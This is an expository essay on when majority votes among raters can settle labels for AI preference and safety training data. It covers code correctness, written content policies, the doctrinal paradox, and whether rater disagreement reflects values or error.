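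Two experts differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if they had picked points on the scale at random. On comments, they differed by 1.93 points, almost exactly the random figure. People with strong and opposite tastes would produce the same number, so this doesn't mean the experts answered carelessly. A developer would learn very little from a majority label about what kind of comments the next programmer prefers.

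Complexity is partly a factual matter, but the experts sometimes disagreed because some considered a program's worst-case performance and others its average performance. The prompt didn't specify which, so both could be right.

The study also shows why a team shouldn't take correctness for granted when it asks raters about style. One pair has two versions of the same function for generating Fibonacci numbers, one with a few comments and one with many. One expert strongly preferred the version with more comments, and two preferred the other. Both versions crash when called with 0.

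Raters agree more often when they can try the programs. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 conversations and chose the better response without seeing the original votes. They agreed with those votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time (a kappa of 0.67). *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) reports an average kappa of about 0.26 between people who judged generated code in the CoNaLa dataset. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to running the code. Many of the disagreements in BigCodeArena were over two programs that both ran but handled input or error messages differently.

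### Run the code, then check the tests, then vote

The team should run the code first. If one program passes the tests and the other fails, the correctness label should match the test results, even if every rater preferred the program that failed. If both fail, neither is correct, and the team should leave the pair out of any data meant to teach correctness. If both pass, raters can vote on which is better written, as long as the team records the result as a preference.

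If someone has a specific reason to doubt a test, experts should review it before the team uses the result. For example, a rater may point out that the test requires something the prompt never asked for, or several strong models may fail the same problem in the same way. The experts should check whether the prompt, or a convention that any competent programmer would follow, supports each of the test's requirements.

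*SWE-Cycle* (2026) had professionals review whether a test script or a judge model had graded a program correctly, rather than counting the script and the model as two votes. The reviewers were given the problem description, a reference solution, the submitted code and the record of what happened when it ran. They averaged about an hour per task. A second researcher rechecked 48 of their decisions without seeing the originals and found one that needed correcting.

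Voting on correctness is a last resort, for when nobody can run the code and nobody can review the tests. Liu and colleagues note that some programs need special hardware or exact software versions, and that others are only fragments. Three developers can still correct one another's mistakes when judging a short fragment, as long as the team asks only whether it does what the prompt requires and lets them answer that they can't tell. For a security question, the results above favour a specialist or a static analyzer over three generalists. If one of the three names an input that would make the program fail, the others should work through the code with that input before anyone counts the votes.

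## When is a policy violation clear enough to settle by vote?

A written policy can give raters a standard that doesn't depend on their tastes, as a test does for code. Unlike a test, though, a policy can't be run, so a person has to read the response and the rule and decide whether the rule covers it. A vote can correct mistakes in that decision, but it can't supply a definition missing from the policy.

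### Applying a rule and judging harm

Raters can answer "Does this response break rule 4?" by applying a written rule, even if they dislike it. "Is this response harmful?" can sound like the same question, but raters have to use their own standards to answer it, so two careful raters can disagree without either making a mistake.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive labeling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive labeling, raters apply one view set out in the guidelines, while descriptive labeling surveys the raters' own views. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better, but they argue that a team has to choose, because labels collected without a choice neither record the range of opinion nor apply one standard consistently. A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive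 labels.

They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, all of which had split an earlier panel of three raters 2–1. Three new groups of 20 raters labeled all 200 posts, each group with different instructions.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
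| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. For comparison, if three of 20 raters dissented on every post, two raters picked at random would agree 73% of the time, and if only one dissented, they would agree 90%.

The group with the short definition had a written rule that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group, or someone for belonging to one. But these raters agreed with each other no more often than those who gave their personal feelings, and Röttger and colleagues found no systematic difference between the posts that divided each group. They conclude that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. Raters using the short definition still have to decide what counts as abuse, which is most of deciding whether a post is hate speech.

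The experiment measured agreement, so it can't show that the raters with detailed guidelines applied them correctly. It also used one policy and posts of at most 140 characters, which are much easier to check than long chatbot answers. Still, a kappa of 0.78 on posts chosen for disagreement is good evidence that detailed instructions can remove most of the disagreement over whether a post breaks a rule.

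### Four conditions for a clear violation

A team can treat a violation as clear enough for a vote if it meets four conditions:

- The rule is in writing, and raters can see it as they work.
- The rule defines the words on which the case depends.
- The case falls within an example that the rule gives.
- Raters who cite the rule agree on whether the response breaks it.

The same conditions apply to a clear non-violation, with an example of permitted content instead of a breach.

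Undefined words cause trouble even in very simple rules. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote mock policies for office clothing, school meals, apartment dogs and online comments. Twenty raters judged whether each item broke the relevant policy. Another 20 didn't see the policy and reported only whether the features it prohibited were present, such as whether a dog was large. Raters who knew the policy found fewer violations than the other group's answers implied, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. They were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 prohibited features. People seem less willing to call a dog large when that means it isn't allowed. A weight limit would leave less room for their judgment to shift in this way.

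Balagopalan and colleagues infer that a team can't reliably tell whether a rule is broken from raters' answers to separate factual questions, and should ask raters directly. For contentious items, the two methods often gave significantly different results, in up to 63% of cases for meals.

A team can't check whether raters who cite the rule agree unless it records which rule each rater relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most labeling projects don't record this. If one rater marks a response as a violation for harassment and another for disclosing private information, their labels match, although they may disagree about both rules. The safety benchmark *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) keeps a fuller record, in which a language model judge answers yes-or-no questions written for each prompt, gives its evidence, and notes any exemption. A response counts as unsafe if at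 least one answer reveals a problem that no exemption covers.

These records also help a team interpret dissent. A rater who can't connect a label to anything in the rule has probably made a mistake, and the majority can safely overrule that label. If the rater can point to a word that supports the minority reading, the rule may be unclear.

### Three responses under one rule

Suppose a company has this rule:

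> Rule 4. A response must not reveal where a private individual lives, either by street address or by a map location precise enough to find the home. For example, a response breaches this rule if a user names a former classmate and the response gives the classmate's street and house number. A response may explain how users can get their own address removed from a website.

Five raters judge three responses.

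| Request and response | Vote | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks where an old school friend lives. The response gives the street and house number. | 4–1 for a breach | The dissenter missed the address in the last paragraph. |
| A user wants their own address taken off a people-search site. The response explains the site's removal form. | 4–1 for no breach | The dissenter saw the word "address" and stopped reading. |
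| A user asks where the mayor of a small town lives. The response gives the street and house number. | 3–2 for a breach | The raters disagree about whether a mayor is a "private individual". |

A majority vote corrects an oversight in the cases of the school friend and the people-search site. Both cases match an example in the rule, and the dissenters would probably change their labels if someone showed them what they had missed.

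The raters disagree about whether a mayor is a private individual at home. Three think so, because a mayor's home has nothing to do with the job. The other two think that nobody who holds public office is a private individual. Rereading won't settle this, because Rule 4 doesn't define the term and both readings are sound. The disagreement is therefore valid, even though everyone is trying to apply the same rule.

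If the company takes the majority label, it learns only which reading was more common among these five people. Suppose 60% of all its raters share the majority's reading. A panel of five would find a breach 68% of the time. Two panels judging similar cases would reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time, and the reward model would learn from both.

Instead, the company should decide what the rule means. It could add that "private individual" includes people in public office unless they live in an official residence, and list the mayor as an example. Raters would then relabel the item and any others that depended on the term. Anyone who still found no breach would be making an error, which a vote could correct. Or the company could choose the opposite definition. Either choice affects officials' safety and the public's ability to scrutinize them, so someone responsible for the policy should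 make the decision and give reasons for it.

Röttger and colleagues describe disagreement in prescriptive labeling as "a call to action", because either raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare fixing inadequate guidelines to how legal systems handle unclear laws. Agencies issue regulations that make vague statutes precise, legislatures amend the statutes, and American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide behavior.

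He and colleagues also tested the idea on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Revising ambiguous rules made a panel of AI judges significantly more consistent, as did telling the judges how to interpret the rules. Consistency doesn't show that a revision was good, since a rule against mentioning any address would also get consistent verdicts. He and colleagues acknowledge that legislators sometimes leave words open to interpretation on purpose because they can't foresee every case, but courts and precedents limit the resulting confusion. A company that leaves a word open needs a substitute for courts and precedents, such as a named person who decides disputed cases and adds each decision to the rule as an example.

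### Safety datasets with many raters per item

Most labeling projects use three to five raters per item, too few to measure how divided people are. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten per item. The researchers built a safety benchmark from AI regulations in 13 language settings, then showed raters a sample of items with the relevant rule and asked whether each item broke it. Raters matched the benchmark's label 88.1% of the time on simple requests, but only 72.6% of the time on chatbot responses designed to be borderline.

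Voting helped with these difficult responses, and the majority matched the label on 82.7% of them. If each rater had an independent 72.6% chance of being right on every response, the majority would have matched the label on about 89%. The shortfall suggests that many raters made the same mistake, or read the rule in the same unintended way.

The benchmark's labels are uncertain because each records agreement among at least four of five language models. Zhao and colleagues discarded items on which the models were more divided, so the sample probably leaves out some of the hardest cases. The instructions to raters also left room for disagreement. One example treats a user's question about how to break into a house as a violation of the rule "Do not provide instructions for illegal activities", but a literal reader could object that a question doesn't provide instructions.

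*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports far more labels per item. In one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any of them meant the rater considered the reply unsafe. Experts who write rating guidelines also labeled the conversations.

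The majority of raters disagreed with the experts on 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts found the reply unsafe and the majority found it safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. With more than a hundred raters per conversation, hiring more would be unlikely to change many of these verdicts. The raters may have missed violations that experts know to look for, or the experts may have had a stricter standard. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from error and poor task design. (Some raters also contradict their own earlier harm ratings, as a later section explains.)

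In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for causes in the same data. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that used features such as "the chatbot changes the subject" to predict which replies the person would call unsafe. They then compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

Some raters marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot. This is a rater error that clearer instructions could prevent. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended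 to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A third group objected to follow-up questions that kept a harmful topic going.

The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly say whether changing the subject or asking a follow-up question was acceptable. Oesterling and colleagues therefore recommend clarifying the policy, but warn that this often involves choosing between values, as in the case of the mayor. Their fitted rules are only indirect evidence of what raters were thinking, and the researchers used only AI raters to test whether editing a text changed the verdict.

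Röttger and colleagues cite a study across eight countries in which views on the harm of sexually explicit language varied widely, while people in every country considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful. For content about mass murder or trafficking, even asking annotators whether it is harmful may produce a clear majority, though they still need a written rule that defines what counts as support.

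### The line between hateful and offensive

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labeled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the 950 test-set posts on which raters disagreed. On 405 of them (42.6%), all three raters labeled the post hate speech or offensive and disagreed only about which label applied. On the other 57.4%, at least one rater labeled the post normal.

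They then trained a classifier on the majority labels. It was right on 80% of the posts where raters agreed and 58% of those where they disagreed. When it got a boundary post wrong, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71. Soft labels reduced this average to 0.65 but did not significantly improve accuracy on disputed posts. Predicting each rater's label separately and averaging the predictions reduced it to 0.50, but accuracy on disputed posts fell to 54.5%.

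The fall from 80% to 58% is weaker evidence against majority voting than it seems. The classifiers were scored against the majority label, so one that sided with the outvoted rater was counted wrong even if that rater had the better case. Training on soft labels produced almost the same fall, so majority labels probably didn't cause it. The classifier trained on majority labels, which hide the margin of the vote, was the most confident of the three when it was wrong, and this overconfidence is stronger evidence against majority voting.

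Muhumuza and colleagues argue that raters apply different thresholds for hate, and that carelessness doesn't explain the splits. HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs that chose different labels for a boundary post, the words both raters highlighted made up more than half of the words either highlighted. These raters had evidently read the same passage and classified it differently. But a rater who had misunderstood the difference between "hate speech" and "offensive" would highlight the same words too.

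The researchers concede that three raters per post are too few to distinguish different thresholds from noise, because a 2–1 split might mean one person misread the post. If every post had a clear answer and each rater independently got it wrong 10% of the time, three raters would still split 2–1 on 27% of posts. Twenty raters with the same error rate would have nine or more dissenters on only about one post in 17,000, so a near-even split among 20 people would almost rule out random mistakes. It still wouldn't show whether the raters had different values or had read a vague instruction differently.

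Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the two categories with a scale of harm, perhaps from 1 to 5. That would record more about each rater's view. But a platform that removes hateful posts and leaves offensive ones up would still have to choose and justify the score at which removal starts.

### Agreement doesn't make a rule just

Raters can agree closely on how to apply a rule that most people would reject. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that classified violence on television. Its detailed scheme produced high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The paper concludes that tasks like this should rely on people's ordinary understanding instead of exhaustive definitions. This suits a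 team that wants to know what viewers consider violent. A team enforcing a policy still needs definitions, but high agreement among its raters doesn't show that the definitions are good.

Suppose a policy bans every use of a slur, even by members of the targeted group who have reclaimed it. Five raters may unanimously and correctly find that a post breaks this rule. Their vote settles whether the post complies, but it doesn't justify the rule. The company owes that justification to the people whose posts it removes, and it can't get one from raters who were told to ignore their own opinions.

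Röttger et al. point out that a written rule at least gives critics something specific to challenge, but they warn that choosing which view to write down can disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people have no part in the choice. A company can ask the public to vote on the rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did this with about 1,000 American adults, who cast over 38,000 votes on proposed principles for an AI system. He et al. note that some of the proposals contradicted each other and that many would be too vague to serve as laws. A public vote can show which aims people support, but someone still has to turn those aims into rules that raters can apply.

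Raters who think a rule is unjust also need a way to say so. If the form offers only "breach" and "no breach", they can object only by giving a false label. With a separate comment box, they can label compliance accurately and send their objection to someone who can change the rule.

### When one report should outweigh four

A majority vote treats a missed violation and a false alarm as equally serious. If the violation is working instructions for a weapon, missing it is far worse than a false alarm.

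Suppose 1% of responses contain a severe violation deep in a long answer. Each of five raters notices such a violation half the time and wrongly reports one in 1% of safe responses. If one rater reports a violation and four don't, the four are probably right, because the chance of a violation is only about 3%. But if a review costs $20 and a missed violation costs $5,000, reviewing the response prevents an average loss of about $160. A review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation exceeds the cost of the review divided by the cost of a miss, which is 0.4% here.

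Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, describe a case where raters outvoted a severe label. A post said that a woman deserved to be executed by hydrogen bomb. Two raters found no sexism in it, and the third called it incitement. The researchers judged the incitement label valid.

A minority label should lead to a review instead of deciding the final label, because a team that accepted every minority label would take in a lot of noise. In a dataset of 20,000 posts, five kinds of sexism that are harder to recognize, including threats and dehumanization, made up 10.9% of the labels under majority vote and 26.1% when researchers took the least popular label for each post. Experts put the figure at 12.0%, much closer to the majority's. For threats alone, the experts' share was nearly double the majority's (1.75% against 0.92%),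 although the two were equal in the test set. In a sample of 100 disputed posts from a second dataset, an expert found a reasonable basis for 69% of the disagreements.

As with factual errors, a report is credible enough to trigger a review if it identifies the passage and the rule it breaks. The reviewer should check that passage without counting the other raters' labels. Unlike OpenAI's practice of keeping the most severe of three labels, this review leaves a safe response in the dataset when the report is wrong. If the reviewer can't decide because the rule is unclear, the response should stay out of the training data until the company amends the rule.

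## What exactly should raters be asked to vote on?

Most preference labels record a rater's answer to "Which response is better?", which requires weighing accuracy, tone, length and much else. Few items are purely factual or purely a matter of taste when raters are asked that question. A developer who wants a vote to correct mistakes usually has to ask something narrower, such as whether a response is accurate, whether its code works or whether it breaks a rule.

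### A popular answer that most raters know is wrong

Suppose a parent asks how to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue. Response A is warm and playful, but wrongly says the sky reflects the sea. Response B is flat but correct, and says air scatters blue light more than red. Five raters answer two questions.

| Rater | Does A contain a false claim? | Which response is better? |
|---|---|---|
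| 1 | Yes | B |
| 2 | Yes | B |
| 3 | Yes | A |
| 4 | No | A |
| 5 | No | A |
| Majority | Yes, 3–2 | A, 3–2 |

Each rater's answers are consistent. Rater 3 knows that the claim is false but thinks tone matters more for a six-year-old, while raters 4 and 5 believe the myth. If the developer records only the second column, the reward model learns to score A above B, although most of the raters spotted the mistake. The record also won't show that two of the three votes for A rest on a factual error. If someone showed raters 4 and 5 a physics textbook, they might switch to B, or they might still choose A for its tone, as rater 3 did. Either way, their preferences would then be informed.

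*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a preference as a set of qualities, such as factual accuracy, politeness and length, each with a weight that changes with the prompt and the responses. On this account, two raters can disagree because they scored a quality differently or because they weighted it differently. A rater who misses a fact may score accuracy differently from one who catches it. Differences in taste often affect the weights, but they can also affect the scores, since people differ over what sounds friendly.

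In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had 377 crowdworkers compare answers with planted faults, and the crowdworkers made choices like those of raters 3, 4 and 5. The study converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Based on those ratings, a 100-word answer with about three major factual errors would take 58% of the points against a correct answer half as long, counting a tie as half a point. One of the faulty answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Expert raters ranked the short correct answers higher, but they judged only 200 comparisons.

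Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This helped GPT-4, which they also used as a judge. On the overall question, GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones (1206 against 1096), but on accuracy alone it rated the short correct ones higher (1158 against 993). Separate questions did little for the crowdworkers, who rated short answers about equally accurate whether they were correct (963) or had major errors (955). Asking about accuracy separately is of little use if raters don't check the facts.

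### The doctrinal paradox

Splitting a question can also change the result even when every rater answers carefully. Suppose a company accepts a response only if it is accurate and follows the company's policy.

| Rater | Accurate? | Compliant? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Each rater has applied the rule correctly, yet a majority considers the response accurate, a majority considers it compliant, and a majority rejects it. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can arise when several judges apply a legal doctrine with more than one condition.

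No way of counting votes can remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no method can at once treat all voters alike, settle every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone, and always produce consistent verdicts. The company has to give up at least one of these. If it has raters vote on the two conditions and derives acceptability from the results, it gives up the second, because acceptability is no longer decided by a vote on acceptability itself.

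According to *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), it is unclear whether the paradox matters much in practice. It would not be rare under Condorcet's assumptions. If three raters are each right 80% of the time on each condition and their errors are all independent, about one in ten acceptable responses would produce it.

### Which vote is more accurate?

*Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) uses Condorcet's theorem to compare the two procedures. The table applies its model to the three raters above and gives the chance of a correct verdict.

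| The response is | Vote on each condition, then combine | Vote on acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and compliant | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| At fault on one condition | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| At fault on both | 98.9% | 99.5% |

The direct vote rejects more good responses because a rater who misjudges either condition votes no. Each rater approves an acceptable response only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). For the same reason, the direct vote also catches slightly more bad responses, sometimes by luck. For example, a rater who believes a false claim but mistakes a harmless sentence for a violation still correctly votes to reject.

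The better procedure therefore depends partly on how good the responses are. If 80% of responses meet each condition, independently of the other, voting on the conditions gives the correct verdict 84.4% of the time and the direct vote 78.9%. If only 30% meet each condition, the direct vote is slightly more accurate, at 94.2% against 93.8%. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the direct vote can win when voters are few or weak and the conditions are rarely met. Voting on the conditions is always more likely to reach the right verdict for the right reasons, which matters to a developer who wants to train on the accuracy labels themselves. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalized the model and also favored voting on the conditions.

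With weaker raters, a larger panel can make the direct vote worse. Raters who are right 65% of the time on each condition approve an acceptable response only 42% of the time, so a very large panel would almost always reject it, even though the same panel would almost always be right if it voted on each condition separately.

All these figures are based on the assumption that a rater's mistake about one condition doesn't affect their judgment of the other. Real raters often let their general impression of a response influence every judgment they make about it, as the nearly identical helpfulness and correctness scores in HelpSteer2 suggest. Having different people answer the accuracy and policy questions would make the assumption more realistic.

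### What a split vote costs

Three raters who judge five conditions separately produce 15 labels instead of three. The extra work is smaller than it looks, because a careful rater has to consider all five conditions before giving an overall verdict anyway. However, questions about accuracy also require evidence and time.

The more conditions a response must meet, the more likely a good response is to fail at least one vote. In the example above, the majority is right about any one condition 89.6% of the time. A response that meets two conditions therefore passes both votes 80% of the time, but one that meets five passes all five only 58% of the time. The direct vote would pass that response only 25% of the time. A company with many conditions needs better evidence for each, or it will reject a lot of good responses.

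*Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of Bovens and Rabinowicz's work, raises two further problems. A voter who wants to block a result can vote against a condition they believe is met, so a rater who dislikes a response's tone could mark it inaccurate. The result can also depend on how finely the question is divided. Suppose a policy forbids both harassment and the disclosure of private information. One rater finds harassment, another finds a disclosure, and the third finds neither. They vote 2–1 that the response breaks the policy, but 2–1 against each specific breach. Someone should check the passages that the two raters flagged.

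### Choosing the rule that combines the answers

The rule "accurate and compliant" requires no trade-off, since a response must pass both tests. Choosing between two responses does require a trade-off when each is better in some respect. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. One answer names two options and mentions cost, while the other picks a single option and is very short. The first answer meets the first two of the four criteria, and the second meets the last two. If the first two criteria carry 70% of the weight, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and if the last two carry 70%, the second wins by the same margin. The list of criteria gives no reason to prefer either set of weights, so whoever picks a winner has added a value judgment.

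Judges often add their own rule for combining criteria without mentioning it. Pan, Xia and colleagues gave the language model GPT-6.1-sol 400 comparisons in which each response was better than the other on at least one criterion, and didn't tell it how to trade off the criteria. It picked a winner in 176 comparisons, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off it had made. It picked no winners when the instructions allowed one only if that response was better on some criterion and worse on none. The tasks were simple and artificial, but the results show that a judge can follow a combining rule when the instructions state it.

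A rule this strict leaves some pairs undecided. On HUMAINE, a dataset in which people scored four criteria and also chose an overall winner, it settled 78% of 30,425 comparisons. When the rule and the person both picked a winner, their choices differed less than 1% of the time. Letting three criteria outvote the fourth settled another 2.5% of comparisons, with 3.9% disagreement. In almost a third of these cases, the outvoted criterion was trust, ethics and safety, which a company might not want the others to override.

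MultiPref can be used to check whether raters differ in their weights or in their scores. Its raters recorded preferences on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as well as an overall preference (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Pan, Xia and colleagues applied the strict rule to 2,707 of these judgments. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when it used that rater's own criterion scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of the other three raters. Because the strict rule makes no trade-offs, different weights can't explain the increase, so the raters must have judged the qualities differently. Some may have missed a false claim and others may have had a different idea of what is helpful, but the study doesn't separate the two.

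The 0.6% may be misleadingly low, because a rater who has already decided which response they prefer can fill in the other boxes to match. If raters do this, adding criteria to the same form would produce more labels but little new information about accuracy.

### A fixed order for legal answers

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built preference data entirely from separate judgments. Four language models answered 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using passages that sometimes lacked the answer. Another model then judged each of the 2,400 responses, with a separate call for each criterion:

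1. Answer behavior: did the response attempt an answer or decline to give one?
2. Faithfulness: do the supplied passages support it?
3. Correctness: does it match the expert's reference answer?
4. Completeness: does it include the essential rule or exception?

If the passages contained the answer, two responses were ranked by the first criterion on which they differed. If the passages didn't contain it, declining to answer ranked above attempting an answer. Ties were common, and only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons produced a preference pair.

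The project repeated the labeling with three more models to see how much depended on the judge.

| Criterion | Average agreement between two judges | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Answer behavior | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 0.379 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 0.722 |

A single agreement score for "which answer is better" would have hidden the weak result for faithfulness. The kappa for faithfulness is low partly because the judges called most responses fully supported, which raises the agreement expected by chance. A team that saw these figures would know to clarify the faithfulness instructions first.

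When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. Most of that stability comes from the easiest criterion, answer behavior, which decided 957 of the 1,220 pairs. Of those, 99.8% kept their direction. This implies that only about 62% of the remaining 263 did, although most of the others probably became ties.

All the judges were language models, so they may share errors that comparing them wouldn't reveal. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models doesn't replace validation by legal experts, and that their order is only one way to rank the criteria. It puts faithfulness before correctness, so a legally wrong answer that the passages fully support beats a correct answer that they only partly support. That makes sense for a system meant to rely on its sources, but a person seeking legal advice might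 want the opposite order.

### Is the item subjective, or the question?

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how much disagreement depends on the format of the question. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, with two students per pair. In one round, the students rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, the same students saw the same responses side by side, picked the better one and said whether it was a little or much better.

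Agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences, but the students disagreed about different items in each. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two formats' sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets, and the correlation between the sizes of the disagreements was 0.2. They conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that disagreement depends largely on the wording of the task and the choice of raters.

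Individual students' preferences also changed with the format. A student's ratings implied the same preference as their direct choice 60% of the time and the opposite preference 12% of the time. In the remaining cases, the student showed a preference in only one format. Two different students who both compared the responses directly agreed 59% of the time, so changing the format made about as much difference as changing the person.

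The experiment can't show that the format caused all of this. No student answered twice in the same format, so some may have changed their minds or answered carelessly the second time. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so students could decide again what it meant each time they answered. The evidence about the choice of raters comes from comparing the students with fairly small language models, whose ambiguous items hardly overlapped with the students'. That comparison is weak evidence of what a different group of people would have done.

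Even so, a split vote is weak evidence that an item is subjective. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) excluded the pairs that divided raters most, as HelpSteer2 had, on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. If the task is subjective, the dissenting labels may be worth keeping, but if raters missed something, someone should find out what.

Choosing prompts that seem objective doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and Aji left out creative writing and role-play because people judge them subjectively, yet crowdworkers and experts still agreed barely more than chance on the overall question (kappa = 0.08). The prompt about the sky would have passed the same filter because its factual part has one right answer, but raters disagreed about which response was better, partly because they were also judging tone.

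A team should therefore apply the word "subjective" to a question asked of particular raters. For example, it can accurately record that five raters split 3–2 on which explanation they preferred for a child. The team can still check whether the sky reflects the sea, and keep the 3–2 split as information about taste.

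## Can treating disagreement as pluralism hide carelessness or bias?

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the question "Do antibiotics cure a cold?" Answer A correctly says they don't and quotes a doctor, while answer B says they do. Eighty-five raters prefer A. Of the 15 who chose B, five clicked the wrong button, four clicked at random, three believe the myth, and three rejected A because the doctor has a foreign name.

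A developer who counts every minority label as a perspective would record 15% support for B. A model trained to answer in the same proportions would tell about one user in seven that antibiotics cure colds. A system that learned each rater's taste separately could do worse, because it might learn from the last three raters to avoid quoting doctors with foreign names.

Few defenders of minority labels would keep these 15, since anyone can look up what antibiotics do. The problem is harder when raters score something they can't look up, such as how harmful a request is. A dissenting score may be a considered judgment, a prejudice or a random click, and a policy of keeping all dissent treats all three the same.

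### Answers from people with no opinion

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers debate how to combine preferences without first checking whether the labels express preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had no settled opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Converse called such answers non-attitudes.

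Other answers depend on the question's wording. People choose differently when they hear of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues use the term "constructed preference" for a view formed on the spot from whatever stands out. They think it carries some information but warn against treating it as a stable value.

They propose checking whether raters are consistent. If a rater gives very different scores to the same thing, at least one of the scores is a poor guide to what that person values. To see how often this happens, they examined two public datasets in which the same people had scored identical or similar material.

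### One greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

In the first dataset, PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to 21 language models (*PRISM-X*, 2026). Raters scored each response on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show raters the number.

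Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In 44 of these, both items had the same prompt, response and model. The researchers sorted these 44 pairs into four kinds.

| Kind | Explanation | One rater's scores for the same response | Cases |
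|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to give a score | An accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden for other players to find: 89 and 15 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention distorts the score | A response that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 |
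| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the issue but hasn't made up their mind | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

In the most extreme case, a user wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" One rater scored this exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. If three people had given those scores, a developer might have concluded that they expected different things from a greeting, but differences between people can't explain scores that all came from one rater.

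But raters may have scored the greeting relative to the responses shown with it. PRISM's raters saw competing responses together, and the model with the highest score continued the conversation. A rater might give a plain greeting 100 beside a broken response and 10 beside a friendlier one. The rater may then have had a clear preference each time, and the mistake would be to read the slider as an absolute measure of quality. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report which other responses appeared beside the repeated ones.

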